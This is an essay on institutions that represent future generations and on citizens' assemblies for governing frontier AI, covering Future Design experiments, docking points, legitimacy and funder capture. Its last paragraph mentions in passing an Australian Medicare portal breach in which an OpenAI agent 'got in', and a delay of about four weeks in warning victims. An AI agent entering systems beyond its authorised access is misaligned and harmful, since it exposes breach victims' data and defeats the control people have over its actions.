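Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, comment on draft laws and intervene in court cases. Four years later, a new constitution made his successor a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman, with less independence. Israel's parliament had a commissioner from 2001 to 2006 who could request information about bills and time to comment on them. Parliament did not appoint another after that.

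John and MacAskill take these cases as a sign that offices with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. But two cases are not much evidence, and neither commissioner could block a law outright. If anything, what happened to them suggests that even an office with fairly modest powers can provoke political opposition.

The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations. Public bodies must publish a response. They must also take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to deal with the matter. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie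 Howe, had opposed. The first minister cited its cost and environmental effects, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition contributed.

The Welsh act does not cover private companies. A deeper problem with national offices, as Thompson points out, is that borders matter less the further ahead we look. People who live in Wales in 2200 may descend mainly from people who now live elsewhere, and the state itself may have changed. Thompson therefore thinks an international trustee will eventually be necessary, whereas Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, argues that each country should design its own office to represent its future citizens.

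Member states had blocked earlier formal proposals for a UN guardian of future generations. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, together with the Global Digital Compact. Governments promised to take later generations into account, but they only took note of Secretary-General Guterres's proposal to appoint a special envoy. They also agreed to review progress during the Assembly session that begins in September 2028. The declaration gave nobody the power to question an AI developer or to demand a reply from the developer's host state.

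### Speaking as someone from a later decade

In Japan's Future Design movement, some participants in a discussion take the role of an "imaginary future generation" and argue with the others from that point of view. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who proposed the method, recalls his surprise on hearing that the Iroquois of North America had considered decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come (Saijo 2019).

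*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 180 Japanese students in groups of three. The groups formed 12 chains of five, with each group representing a generation. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options. For the first group in a chain, Option A paid ¥3,600 and Option B paid ¥2,700, to be divided among the members. Choosing A cut both amounts by ¥900 for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

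If all five groups chose B, each would receive ¥2,700, for a total of ¥13,500. If all chose A, they would receive ¥3,600, ¥2,700, ¥1,800, ¥900 and nothing, for a total of ¥9,000. But each group would earn more for itself by choosing A, and later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones.

In seven of the chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, but still shared in the present group's money. In the other five chains, nobody had this role.

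| | Nobody spoke for later groups | One member spoke for later groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option (B) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| First group in each chain that chose it | 1 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Average length of discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The other members seem to have changed their minds too. Just over half of them favoured B by the end, compared with 28% of people in the groups without a spokesperson. Having a spokesperson made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less concerned for others on a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose B, compared with none of the nine without one.

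The spokespeople were not perfectly reliable proxies, since 10 of the 33 whose final view was clear favoured A. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 60 groups suggests, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the decisions were not independent. The first groups had no earlier choices to see, and the difference between them was large, but there were only 12 of them.

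Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, while people today can't see those who will be alive in 2100. Each group of three had one spokesperson, the equivalent of about 33 in an assembly of 100.

In a later study, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had individuals play alone. Each player first made a request as a member of the next generation and then chose as themselves. This made players 15.8% more likely to pick the sustainable option, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

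Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan online. They asked a random half to imagine a trip to 2050, write about what they saw and return as representatives of future generations. This raised support for each of four carbon taxes, relative to a policy without one, by 11 to 13 percentage points. The instructions also reminded this half that present emissions affect the future climate, which may have increased their support. The taxes were hypothetical, and the researchers had described three of the four as good for economic growth. The researchers note that other studies found little effect on city dwellers in Bangladesh and none on willingness to donate to environmental groups.

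### Water bills in Yahaba

Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in northern Japan, has used Future Design since 2015. Its best-known decision concerned water pipes, which last for decades and are expensive to replace. The town had begun holding workshops on the subject several years earlier. According to Yoshioka, the official who ran them, residents at first wanted safe, good-tasting water and lower bills. The organisers then took them to the treatment plants and gave them water to taste.

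By March 2012, participants were proposing a ¥200 charge to save for new pipes, according to a timeline in Yoshioka's *将来世代と共創する矢巾町の未来戦略* ("Yahaba's future strategy, created with future generations"). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also reports that residents asked for higher rates before the town tried Future Design. Learning what the pipes cost in the workshops was apparently enough to change their minds.

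The town of Yahaba adopted Future Design in 2015, after a researcher at Osaka University contacted it. In workshops on the town's general strategy, some residents spoke as people living in 2060, while others spoke for the present. The ministry favours the method because, it says, earlier proposals had dealt with problems people already recognised rather than the needs of a future society. The town also used Future Design for a water plan that included higher rates and a 70-year cycle for replacing pipes.

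Yahaba opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019 and later considered writing Future Design into a local ordinance (Yahaba 2024). The case shows that a local government can use the method for years. It doesn't show how much the method changed the town's decisions, because Yahaba had no comparison group and most of these accounts come from officials or from researchers who promote the method.

### What a proxy would ask of AI developers

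In the student experiment, everybody knew that later groups wanted more money. In Yahaba, it was fairly safe to assume that people in 2060 would want working pipes. A proxy has a harder task with frontier AI, because later people might wish that developers had waited for better safety tests or that they had moved faster against disease.

Who should speak for future people may depend on when those people live, because their interests can conflict. Suppose a ten-year delay in AI development postpones a cancer drug from 2040 to 2050. A patient who falls ill in 2042 could die because of the delay, but someone born in 2150 would have the drug either way. If the delay also made a lasting loss of control over AI less likely, the person born in 2150 would have good reason to want it, while the patient might prefer to take the risk. Anyone speaking for people in the distant future therefore has a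 reason to favour delay, unless it would also leave humanity exposed for longer to another danger that AI could reduce.

Organisers can influence participants' answers by choosing which future to describe. Participants who imagine a prosperous 2060 in which AI has cured most cancers will probably ask for faster development, and those who imagine a world run by machines will probably ask for delay. An assembly could assign some members to each future, and have some speak for 2040 and others for 2150. They would then have to argue about which account of the future was more plausible, and the rest of the assembly would hear that future generations may not all want the same thing.

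### Seats, delays and reasons

Reserved seats would let representatives argue for future generations inside an assembly or parliament. Thompson objects that any number of seats would be arbitrary, and that nobody can say who should elect the people in them. One proposal would give members of environmental groups an extra vote for these representatives, which treats other citizens unequally. Another would give every citizen a second vote for special representatives who could delay laws, but the government would have to decide which candidates truly represented future generations.

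An assembly chosen by lot can avoid most of these problems by having members take turns speaking for future generations, as in Future Design, instead of reserving seats for that purpose. Everyone would keep the same chance of selection, but the members would still have no power outside the assembly.

Under Thompson's version of a delaying veto, trustees for future generations could temporarily stop a government action that seriously threatened later people's democratic capacities, but an independent court would have to review the challenge. A host state could give trustees a similar power to delay the release of a model. Such a delay might do great harm. If a model would save 10,000 lives a month, delaying it for six months would result in 60,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

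To justify the delay as a way to prevent extinction, a trustee who counted only the 8.3 billion people alive would need it to lower the risk by at least one in 140,000. If she also counted 65 trillion future people, a reduction of about one in a billion would be enough, and she could justify stopping almost any release. The law would therefore need to limit the power to irreversible steps, such as publishing the trained parameters of a dangerous model, and give the court a short deadline to decide.

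A duty to give reasons would be easier to introduce. A host government would have to publish how its rules on training and release could affect later generations, and reply publicly to a trustee's objections. John and MacAskill suggest that embarrassment might be enough to enforce posterity impact statements, although a state could add financial penalties. The Welsh law already works partly through published replies. Officials could still fill such statements with empty assurances, and opponents of a policy could use disputes over them to delay it.

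Nobody can forecast how a rule on AI would affect employment or health in 2100, so a general statement of its effects would be mostly guesswork. Officials can say with more confidence whether a later government could change the rule, withdraw the model or shut down the system, which is Thompson's narrower concern. If they could not show that this was possible, the trustee would have good grounds for asking a court to order a delay.

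## What would give a global panel authority

A court could order a delay like that because a law would give it the power, but no law requires a government or a developer to do anything with the report of a global citizens' assembly. The assembly's authority would have to come partly from legitimacy, meaning that outsiders have good reasons to give its conclusions weight, and partly from an institution that had agreed to act on them.

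### Legitimacy and acceptance

Political scientists commonly divide legitimacy into three kinds, using terms that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt popularized. Input legitimacy depends on who took part, throughput legitimacy on how the process ran, and output legitimacy on whether the result was good. If an assembly recommended that an outside auditor test every frontier model before release, a supporter could argue that the members resembled the world's population, that they had questioned witnesses from both sides, or that audits would prevent accidents.

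An assembly can do well on one ground and badly on another. The climate assembly of 2021 matched the world's population closely, but its members had little chance to question the experts. A committee of engineers might represent nobody and still write a better audit rule than any assembly. Good results are also hard to demonstrate when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe. If ten years pass without one, nobody can tell whether the audits prevented it or it was never going to happen. An assembly on frontier AI therefore has to rely more on its membership and process.

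Whether people accept a decision is a separate, factual question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Many of them would probably welcome an assembly's call for a slower pace even if the organisers had chosen their own friends as members. Other people might reject a well-run assembly's decision because they disagreed with it.

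### A stag hunt between rivals

Landemore, who proposed the three-tier consultation, would also give an assembly a more ambitious job. In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, argued that it could help rival developers and governments slow down together. The argument in Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) has six steps:

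1. Several heads of AI companies say development may be moving too fast, but they cannot simply agree to slow down, because their race is part of a larger one between the United States and China.
2. American firms and officials use China's progress as their main argument against binding rules. If the race between the two countries ended, the companies would lose that excuse.
3. Both races resemble a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.
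4. The hunters need assurance about one another, and they can have it without a world government to force them.
5. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Independent evaluators inside the companies could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so their reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.
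6. The witness could be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

Some invented numbers show how much trust a stag hunt requires. The table gives the value to one government of each outcome.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If a company has seven rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all seven do is only 48%. For that chance to exceed two-thirds, the company would need to be about 94% sure of each rival.

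The argument fails if a government values a lead more than a shared slowdown. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A witness would then help only if getting caught hurt the cheat, for example because the other side would start racing again before the cheat had gained much. Landemore and Tang think the game is a stag hunt because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to see it differently. Hendrix quotes him as telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

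### Whether Washington and Beijing would trust the witness

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of a slower pace. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down by themselves. China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry was partly responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips, so its reaction does not show that China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms.

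Neither government has said what it thinks of a lay witness. Beijing claims Taiwan and would probably distrust an assembly that a Taiwanese ambassador helped design. It also has its own forum. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, alongside a high-level meeting on AI governance with representatives from dozens of countries.

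Washington or Beijing could dispute the independence of a proportional assembly's Chinese members, depending on how they were recruited. Washington could call them agents of the state if Chinese officials approved the recruitment, and Beijing could call them agents of foreigners if organisers recruited them without approval.

Lay members also could not inspect a data centre or read the records of a training run, so they would depend on inspectors. Governments that distrusted the inspectors would have no reason to trust an assembly that repeated their findings, and the rest might not need the assembly. Other proposals rely on technical checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal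 because the parties don't trust each other. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an international body that would set standards and could use verification to enforce them.

An assembly could still help with disputes that inspectors cannot settle. Suppose inspectors found that a Chinese laboratory had used 20% more computing power than an agreement allowed, and the laboratory said it had needed the extra to fix a safety fault. Someone would have to judge whether the breach was serious enough to release the other parties from the agreement. An assembly could hear both sides in public, and third countries might find its judgement more credible than one from Washington or Beijing.

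### Places to dock

A judgement like that would matter only if someone had agreed to listen. Docking means connecting a deliberation to an institution that can act on its result. In practice, this means promising before the members meet who will receive the report, when they will answer and whether they must explain a refusal. Vague promises cause trouble, as they did at France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Emmanuel Macron told its 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he later rejected three and his government weakened others. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

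Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives a small example of docking that seems to have worked. In 2025 Britain's education department commissioned discussions about AI in schools. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and the government then changed its school AI standards. Davies works for Connected by Data, which ran the project, so this assessment is not independent. But the department had asked for the students' views and had the power to act on them.

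An assembly on frontier AI could dock in several places.

| Dock | What it could do with a recommendation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | Put it before governments from most of the world | Cannot bind a state or a developer |
| Host government | Turn it into law or a condition of purchase | Answers to its own voters, if to any |
| AI safety institute | Build it into the tests for new models | Belongs to one government and often needs the firms' cooperation |
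| Company board | Apply it to the next release | Controls only one firm |

The UN has the widest membership, but its members have yet to agree what the Dialogue is for. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose and its relation to other meetings. Before the first session, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against reducing the Dialogue to two days of scripted national statements. An assembly that got only a slot among such statements would have very little influence despite its large audience.

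In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI. According to Tang, the ministry then chose 447 people who matched the population. They deliberated at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine. Taiwan passed a law that year requiring platforms to check who pays for advertisements. Tang says the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk. Taiwan could act on the result because the advertisements appeared in Taiwan, but it has no such power over AI training in California.

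Safety institutes, such as America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models for governments. They could turn a recommendation about acceptable risk into a pass mark for those tests. They could also influence what an assembly recommends. In the plan for a council of 100 Americans, Frazier expects CAISI to play a central role in compiling and vetting the members' training materials.

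A company board could act fastest, because it could delay a release without waiting for Congress. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing or supplementing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world. But if such a board delayed a release, OpenAI's rivals could carry on, which is the problem the stag hunt describes. The company would also still control most of what its lay directors knew.

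None of these arrangements would let an assembly overrule a host state. If the US government refused an assembly's conditions, other governments could still write them into their own rules for selling or buying AI. The body described in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* could make access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. That would pressure firms that wanted customers in Europe or India, but it would not affect models that a firm kept for its own research or sold only to the American armed forces.

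### The Citizens' Track

The most developed plan for docking at the UN is in a July 2026 white paper by Davies, Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Under the plan, leaders of the new UN and summit processes would create docking points, where officials would hear evidence from public deliberations and respond to it. Funders would pay for local community assemblies and for deliberation across borders, and practitioners would write shared materials.

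In its response to the UN, Davies's group suggested how a docking point might work. An assembly could contribute to the agenda before a Dialogue and have a slot during it. A permanent secretariat could then track what the contribution had changed and tell the participants. At the first Dialogue, citizens elsewhere could have questioned experts by video link.

The white paper was published on the day the first Dialogue opened, together with a casebook of more than 80 public exercises on AI. The exercises involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The casebook shows that people will take part, but it gives less support to the white paper's claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", which the climate assembly of 2021 struggled to do.

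The UN does not appear to have adopted the plan. According to Global Network Initiative's *FINAL REPORT MAP AI Event*, Ambassador Lopez, who co-chaired the first Dialogue, spoke of deliberately including missing voices next time. This was encouraging, but it did not commit the UN to docking points. In Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026), Davies wrote at the end of July that the next steps had no dedicated budget, although the campaign hoped to have hundreds of community assemblies feed into the next Dialogue. In September, the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI events list.

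Davies says another group, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, is planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. If both projects found the money, the co-chairs could receive hundreds of reports before a two-day meeting. Someone would have to condense them, and that person would have a lot of influence over what the governments heard.

### Blind deference and public acceptance

Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies power even when they are well run. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that members resemble the public at first, but then learn things and change their minds while the rest of the public does not. If the members' conclusions became policy, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not remove. A Kenyan farmer may share her age, sex and schooling with a member of the assembly, but she cannot tell from that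 whether the member judged the evidence as she would have.

The farmer already has to defer to executives in San Francisco, but this shows only that an assembly could improve on a very poor arrangement. Lafont opposes assemblies that decide and supports ones that provoke public debate, which suggests a better answer to her objection. An assembly could publish its reasons, the arguments it rejected and the votes of the minority, so that people could check the reasoning before their governments acted on it. In one country, a parliament or a referendum can then have the last word. Neither exists globally, so her objection still partly applies whenever a company or a few governments act directly on a global assembly's advice.

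Past referendums show that voters do not simply follow a citizens' assembly. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 people proposed a new voting system. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60% it needed, but support fell to 39% at a second referendum in 2009. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly favoured allowing abortion for any reason, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Irish opinion had been moving that way for years, so the assembly may have anticipated the result more than it caused it.

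Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested acceptance more directly in a survey experiment with about 3,100 Belgians. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, a citizens' panel raised political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations and lowered it when the government did not adopt them. A global assembly with no formal link to a decision-making body could therefore leave people more cynical than no assembly at all.

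These cases all come from democracies where the members were fellow citizens. In a global assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, only about four would live in the United States. An American might trust it less for that reason, or more because it did not belong to her government, and there is no good evidence yet on which is more likely.

### Capture by the conveners

Whoever convenes an assembly can influence the result by choosing the question, the witnesses and the people who draft the report. A company that pays for the assembly or supplies its software has further influence, since it can end the project or keep the data. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that financial and political incentives currently push everyone with power towards faster development. If so, a host government would not be a neutral convener either.

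The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) concludes that civil society must build the alternative, because "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". It would exclude the AI industry and universities that depend on the industry's money. But civil society groups have interests too. Some of the organisations behind the Citizens' Track also run citizens' assemblies, and would presumably gain work if the UN adopted the idea. They also depend on outside funders, and their early money came from a university, the Swiss foreign ministry and two smaller bodies.

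A global panel may find company money hard to refuse, because few others have offered enough. Tech Policy Press names industry as a possible source of funds for citizens' contributions to the UN Dialogue, but warns of co-option. A company can also fund an exercise and then neglect it. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

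Organisers can limit the control that funders have. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, so that Meta could not cut off the money after a ruling it disliked. For an AI assembly, several companies could pay into a similar trust before anyone sets the question, and trustees they did not appoint could decide how to spend the money. The members should also be able to change the question and call their own witnesses. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, though the UN could more easily put its name to that guarantee than pay for it.

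### Groups that outlast an assembly

Even an independent assembly would eventually disband. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, argues that people who admire assemblies chosen by lot hope for democracy without politics. It proposes instead what the philosopher John Dewey called a public, a group that forms around a shared problem and acts on it together. Members of parties, unions and movements, like citizens of one state, expect to meet again, so they have a reason to compromise.

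One of the essay's examples is an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota whose members include 46 Muslim centres and organisations, 500 childcare centres and groups of rural workers. It helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a majority of one in the state senate.

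A global assembly would have far less ability than ISAIAH to pressure a legislator. The kidney case is less encouraging as a model for frontier AI, because ten years is far too long and the people an AI catastrophe would affect do not yet know who they are. The essay also accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition but not replace it. Organisers could therefore call unions, patient groups and digital rights campaigns as witnesses and give them the report early. An American union that had questioned the assembly's members would have some reason to take their proposals to Congress, and would still be active after the assembly ended.

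### Questions an assembly can answer

An assembly also loses authority if it rules on things its members cannot judge. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing, after an incident, whether institutions behaved properly. It would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, who can work faster and handle information that would be dangerous to share. Officials would choose the response in an emergency, but within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

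Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a lay body in roughly this way in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing genes. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes the review board, whose members included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, it let the research proceed under safeguards close to those that scientists had recommended. The city appointed the members instead of drawing lots and could turn their conditions into local law. *Observer* credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped.

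How much risk is acceptable is a suitable question for a global assembly because the answer depends on values as well as facts. Suppose members would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one developer causes a catastrophe. If ten developers each ran that risk independently, the total would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 3% over 30 years. Members who found 3% too high would have to set a stricter limit for each developer or ask for fewer developers to train frontier models. Experts can calculate the total risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether 3% is too much.

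Experts also disagree about whether a given model meets such a limit, so the conditions for proceeding may matter more than the number. Members could decide whether a developer must prove a model is safe or a regulator must prove it is dangerous. They could also decide what should happen when qualified evaluators reach opposite conclusions, and whether a firm must pay into a compensation fund for people abroad before proceeding. They could not sensibly decide whether a particular model had passed its tests, or write the code that shuts it down.

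Work on the Australian Medicare portal breach would have been divided the same way. Engineers had to find out how OpenAI's agent got in, and officials had to secure the portal. But an assembly could have set a deadline in advance for warning breach victims, and could now judge whether OpenAI's delay of about four weeks was excusable.
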